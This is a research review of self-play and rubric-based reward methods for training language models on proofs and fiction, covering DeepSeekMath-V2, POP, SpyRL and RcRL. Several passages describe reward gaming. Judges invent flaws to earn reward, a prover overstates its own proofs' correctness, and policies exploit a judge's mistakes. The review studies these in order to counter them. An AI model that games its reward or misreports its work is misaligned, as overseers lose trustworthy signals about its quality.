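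If the policy with no checked answers kept improving alongside the fully checked one, self-play wouldn't need an outside check on answers. If each reduction in checking made the collapse happen sooner, developers would know how much training a given supply of checked answers could support. A result in between would matter most in practice. If checking one answer in a hundred kept the votes accurate for the whole run, developers would still need some reliable answers, but only a small fraction of what RLVR uses now.

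## Can rubrics and self-play be combined for open-ended tasks?

Researchers working with Python problems can hide the answers during training and use them afterwards to measure progress. They can't do this with short stories, because there is no single correct answer and good writers given the same prompt will produce quite different stories. A developer who already has the best model also can't ask a stronger one to write the rubric. If there is no expert to consult either, the model being trained has to supply the tasks, the criteria and the marks. It could generate the tasks through self-play and write its own rubric, but its marks are useful only if it judges answers better than it writes them.

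### Measuring the gap

Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it by having a model answer each question many times and grade its own answers. The software then discarded the answers with low grades:

gap = average quality of the answers kept − average quality of all the answers

Suppose 4 of a model's 10 answers are right, and it keeps 5, of which 3 are right. Accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the gap is 0.2. Grading at random would give a gap of about zero, and keeping wrong answers more often than right ones would give a negative gap. A model that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap above 0.01, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the model's original error rate. In this example, the result is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33.

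They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on two sets of mathematics problems, with 128 answers per question. The smallest Qwen models and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap under nearly any grading method, although they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing before giving a score. Under that method, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute. Some medium-sized models had no positive gap when they only labeled answers correct or incorrect.

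The gap also depends on the subject. Most of the models showed none on factual recall questions, probably because a model that can't give the date a treaty was signed can't check a proposed date either.

The gap also shrinks with use. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the answers they had kept, it fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, whatever the size of the model, and the answers became less varied. A formula from Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, helps to explain this. If a model writes two answers and keeps the one it prefers, then

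gap = average difference in quality between two answers × (judge's accuracy − ½)

where accuracy gives more weight to pairs that differ more. If two answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.04. It disappears when all the answers are equally good, even if the judge is excellent. It also disappears when the judge does no better than a coin toss, and it turns negative if training leads the policy to answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.

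The gap is easy to measure in mathematics because the problems have known answers. To test for the gap in fiction, Motwani and colleagues had two Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt and choose the best by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single unselected one more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. These results are evidence of a gap in fiction as measured by GPT-5.2's preferences, which the Qwen models may partly share.

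### Training a judge of proofs

Mathematical proofs are close to the hardest case. A theorem can have many valid proofs, and no program can reliably check one written in ordinary language, but mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof works. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) began with models that were hardly better at checking proofs than at writing them. Models trained only to reach correct final answers often approved proofs with obvious errors. The team therefore used human grades to create a gap between the two abilities.

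They collected 17,503 competition problems that require a proof and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians graded a random sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The team's description of the method gives no number for the proofs that the mathematicians graded. The judge learned to list a proof's faults and then grade it, without seeing a reference solution. Its reward was

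1 − |judge's grade − expert's grade|

This left a loophole, because a judge could correctly give a flawed proof 0 but invent the flaw. The mathematicians also graded some of the judge's criticisms, and the team trained a second judge on those grades to check whether the reported faults were real. The team then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's mark. The average quality of the criticisms, as marked by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first judge's grades for proofs stayed equally accurate.

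The model that writes the proofs, the prover, had a similar fault. When it had to assess its own proof, it tended to call it correct even when the judge easily found errors. In training, it therefore had to follow each proof with an honest assessment, for a reward of

0.76 × judge's grade + 0.24 × (1 − |prover's own grade − judge's grade|) × quality of the assessment

The second judge marks the quality of the assessment. If it always gives full marks, the rewards are:

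| Judge's grade for the proof | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw earns a little, but finding the flaw and repairing it before submitting the proof earns far more.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot and human grading became slower, so the team used extra computation instead. The software ran the judge many times on each new proof, and the second judge checked every reported fault several times. If enough of the harshest analyses survived these checks, the proof got their grade. If no reported fault survived, it got a grade of 1. The software discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with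 experts' judgements.

Reading a proof several times helps when the judge detects an error only occasionally. If each reading has a 20% chance of finding the error, 16 independent readings have a 97% chance. Repetition can't help with an error that the judge never detects, and a proof containing one would enter the training data as correct.

For each competition problem, the prover first wrote 64 proofs, and the judge analysed each proof 64 times. The prover then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal scores. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

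People graded these proofs, so the scores can't be explained by the model learning to exploit an automated judge. But the scores reflect both the trained model and a very large search, so they don't show how much the self-assessment reward or the automatic labels contributed. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence because the team's own judge did the grading.

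The same approach would be harder to apply to fiction, because experts agree less about its quality. Motwani and colleagues cite a study in which expert readers agreed only moderately about creative writing. A judge trained on such grades would learn one grader's taste or a compromise between several graders' tastes.

### Questions from a hidden document

A model can also gain an advantage as a judge by seeing something that it couldn't see as a writer. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, used this idea in POP, which adds rubrics to the kind of document-based self-play used in *SPICE*. One model does every job:

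1. It reads up to 1,024 words of a document, then writes a question and a reference answer.
2. It answers the question up to 32 times without seeing the document.
3. It writes a rubric of at most five weighted criteria, with the document, the reference answer and its other answers in view.
4. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion.

If a medical article reports that a drug often causes drowsiness, the rubric can require an answer to mention drowsiness, while the solver must answer from memory. The software pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, drops pairs whose answers differ in length by more than 100 words, and trains the model on the rest with DPO.

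The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version separately for health questions, creative writing and instruction following. The documents were medical articles, book abstracts and general web text. They also ran two controls on the same material: ordinary pre-training on the documents and imitation of the reference answers. GPT-4.1-mini graded three of the tests, and a program graded IFEval.

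| Model and training | HealthBench (500 conversations) | Creative Writing V3 | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.7 | 42.3 | 31.8 | 12.3 |
| Base, pre-trained on the documents | 27.5 | 41.4 | 33.6 | 14.0 |
| Base, imitating reference answers | 25.9 | 41.9 | 37.5 | 13.7 |
| Base, after POP | 29.6 | 44.3 | 36.7 | 16.2 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 40.4 | 59.8 | 70.3 | 50.1 |
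| Instruction-tuned, after POP | 41.1 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 53.8 |

POP improved both models on every test and beat both controls everywhere except on IFEval with the base model. The controls rule out the simplest explanation, that the models just benefited from reading more text. But the gains are small. The instruction-tuned model gained 0.8 points on HealthBench, which is close to the uncertainty from repeating the test.

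The hidden document seems to have improved the grading only slightly. When the rubric writer couldn't see it, the base model still scored about 29 on HealthBench. Huang and colleagues compared POP's ranking of the answers with a ranking based on GPT-4o-mini's own rubrics. The correlation was 0.34 with the document and 0.33 without it. On the pairs used for training, the two models agreed on which answer was better 85% of the time with the document and 82% without it.

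Choosing only the best and worst answers therefore improved the training's reliability more than hiding the document did. GRPO learns from every score in a group, so such a rough ranking would probably harm it more. POP also trained for only one pass over a fixed set of 1,400 to 2,700 questions, which is too short to test whether the policy would eventually exploit its own rubrics.

### Finding the spy

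*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns writing into a game with a definite answer. In SpyRL, five copies of a model write a story from the same prompt, but the software hides a continuous 20% of the prompt from one of them, the spy. All five then read the stories and vote on which copy was the spy. Because the software assigns the spy, it can check each vote with certainty and reward the correct ones.

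The reward for writing depends on the votes a player receives. If m is the spy's number of votes, v is an ordinary player's, and a is the average over the four ordinary players, then

spy's reward = −β(m − a)

ordinary player's reward = β(m − a)/4 − λ(v − a)

where β and λ set the strength of the two parts. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one ordinary player gets two. The average for ordinary players is 0.5, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The suspected ordinary player gets 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each. The five rewards add up to zero. Majority voting can end in collapse because agreement earns full marks, but in SpyRL five identical stories would earn nothing on average.

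The rewards for writing are less certain than the rewards for voting. Votes can be checked against the spy's actual identity, but the rewards for writing depend on the voters' suspicions, which are a model's judgments, so the writer is still training against a judge. This judge keeps learning, however, because training switches to the voters when they make too many mistakes and back to the writers when the voters identify the spy about 90% of the time.

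To test whether players who write well avoid suspicion, Wang and colleagues ran 100 games and had GPT-4o rank the five outputs in each. On average, players who received more votes as the suspected spy had written worse stories or summaries. But the spy alone could produce this pattern, because missing information tends to make its output both worse and easier to identify. A better test would compare votes with quality among the four ordinary players, who all saw the same prompt.

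Voters might also look for omissions instead of poor writing. A summary that covers every part of a report will draw little suspicion, even if it is too long. This problem would be worse if the spy saw none of the prompt, since its story would probably be about something else. In the paper's main text, the spy receives most of the prompt, but the published instructions for the story game tell the players that the spy received none.

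Ten PhD students ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts, and ranked the trained Qwen3-4B above its starting model on 80% of prompts from one collection and 85% from the other. Novelty and emotion were among the criteria on which its advantage was largest, which suggests that the game doesn't reward only safe, complete stories.

Training with rubrics and GPT-4o as the judge worked about as well as SpyRL. GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's stories to the rubric policy's 48.9% and 48.2% of the time on the two collections, but it may have favoured a policy trained on its own grades. SpyRL also trained for twice as many rounds (100 versus 50). SpyRL avoided about $900 in grading costs, which is a practical advantage if the quality is equal.

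It is less clear that the game itself produced the gains in writing. The instructions asked the writers for subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery, so the policy may have learned to supply these without being asked. The researchers tested a version without a spy but reported results only for mathematics, where it scored 71.6% on MATH-500 against 79.5% for the full game. The skills also didn't transfer everywhere. After training on the mathematics version of the game, the model's stories beat the starting model's only 40.9% of the time.

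### Changing the criteria during training

Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL), the method from Motwani and colleagues, uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge compares every pair of rollouts on one criterion at a time, and a rollout's score on that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. The researchers wrote all 13 criteria before training, whereas EvoLM trains a rubric writer alongside the policy. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story addresses the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

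With three criteria, the weights are ¼, ¼ and ½. Suppose a story competes with seven others and wins three comparisons on following the prompt, five on plot and six on character, which is the newest criterion. Its reward is

¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 5/7 + ½ × 6/7 = 0.71

The researchers chose 100 steps after training separate policies on one criterion each. Each policy's score on its criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Adding a new criterion at that point is meant to redirect the policy before it starts to exploit the old criterion.

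Pairwise comparison also limits exploitation by keeping the average reward at one half, however the policy writes. A trick that appeals to the judge can still spread, because stories that use it will beat stories that don't. Once every story uses the trick, it brings no extra reward, but the reward doesn't train the policy to drop it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with and without each part of the method. GPT-5.2 judged the results on three writing tests. The first two columns show how often it preferred a policy's stories to the starting model's:

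| How the judge used the 13 criteria | FictionBench (%) | Creative Writing V3 (%) | LechMazur (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, absolute scores | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| All at once, in pairs | 69.6 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
| Added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7 | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Added gradually, in pairs (RcRL) | 73.9 | 69.3 | 80.9 |

Most of the improvement in fiction came from comparing stories in pairs. Gradually adding the criteria raised the FictionBench score by another 4.3 points but lowered the LechMazur score. Three runs that added the criteria in random orders scored 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on FictionBench. Their 7-point spread is larger than the apparent gain from adding the criteria gradually.

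The pattern was reversed on HealthBench, where the full method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for gradual criteria with absolute scores and 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to score without a comparison. However, they had built their 13 medical criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so the policy benefited indirectly from the doctors who wrote them.

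In a blind comparison, three professional annotators each read 500 pairs of stories and preferred RcRL's to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. Larger models gained more. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion, which fits the finding that small models have little or no gap to exploit. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.4%, so the method isn't specific to Qwen.

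*Rubric Curriculum RL* reports in its conference abstract that baselines "plateau or collapse within a few hundred steps", while its method, RcRL, continues to improve past 1,000. A comparison over five runs on FictionBench supports the claim about baselines for one of them. The policy trained on a fixed rubric levelled off at 55–65%, while RcRL reached about 75% by step 1,300.

The second half needs more evidence. Training stopped 100 steps after the last criterion was added at step 1,200, too soon to see what happens when the criteria stop changing. The steps were also small, at eight rollouts each, so all 1,300 produced about 10,400 rollouts, roughly a tenth of the number in SpyRL's 100 rounds.

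### What the models did not supply

All four systems reduced the need for people to grade individual answers, but they still relied on human material and human standards:

| System | Outside input | Who judged the final quality |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Competition problems, a grading scale, and experts' grades for proofs and criticisms | Mathematicians for the competitions; its own judge for some other tests |
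| POP | Documents selected for each task, and instructions for writing questions and rubrics | GPT-4.1-mini, and a program for IFEval |
| SpyRL | Prompts and source texts, the rules of the game, and writing advice in the instructions | GPT-4o and ten PhD students for stories; mostly GPT-4o for summaries |
| RcRL | Short stories from which the model derived prompts, and 13 criteria | Three language models and three annotators for fiction |

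The human comparisons of fiction are encouraging, but the starting models' prompts may not have included the criteria used to train the other models. An independent test should add those criteria to the starting model's prompt and have it choose the best of eight stories it writes. If readers like those stories as much as the trained model's, the main benefit of training is avoiding the longer prompt and extra samples. A second control should replace the judge's preferences with random ones.

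Someone other than the developers should recruit the readers, who should not see the criteria. Several people should read each story, so that the results show how much readers disagree as well as which story wins. They should also read many stories by the same policy, because a policy trained for one judge's taste could easily start giving every story the same twist, and a comparison of two stories wouldn't reveal this.

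The developers would need to save the policy at regular intervals and continue training well after the last new criterion or document is added. Readers could then compare answers from early and late versions without knowing which was which. For medical advice, doctors should not help write the rubrics or choose when to stop, and should see only the finished answers. This would reproduce the situation of a developer who has no expert to consult, but experts would still judge the results.
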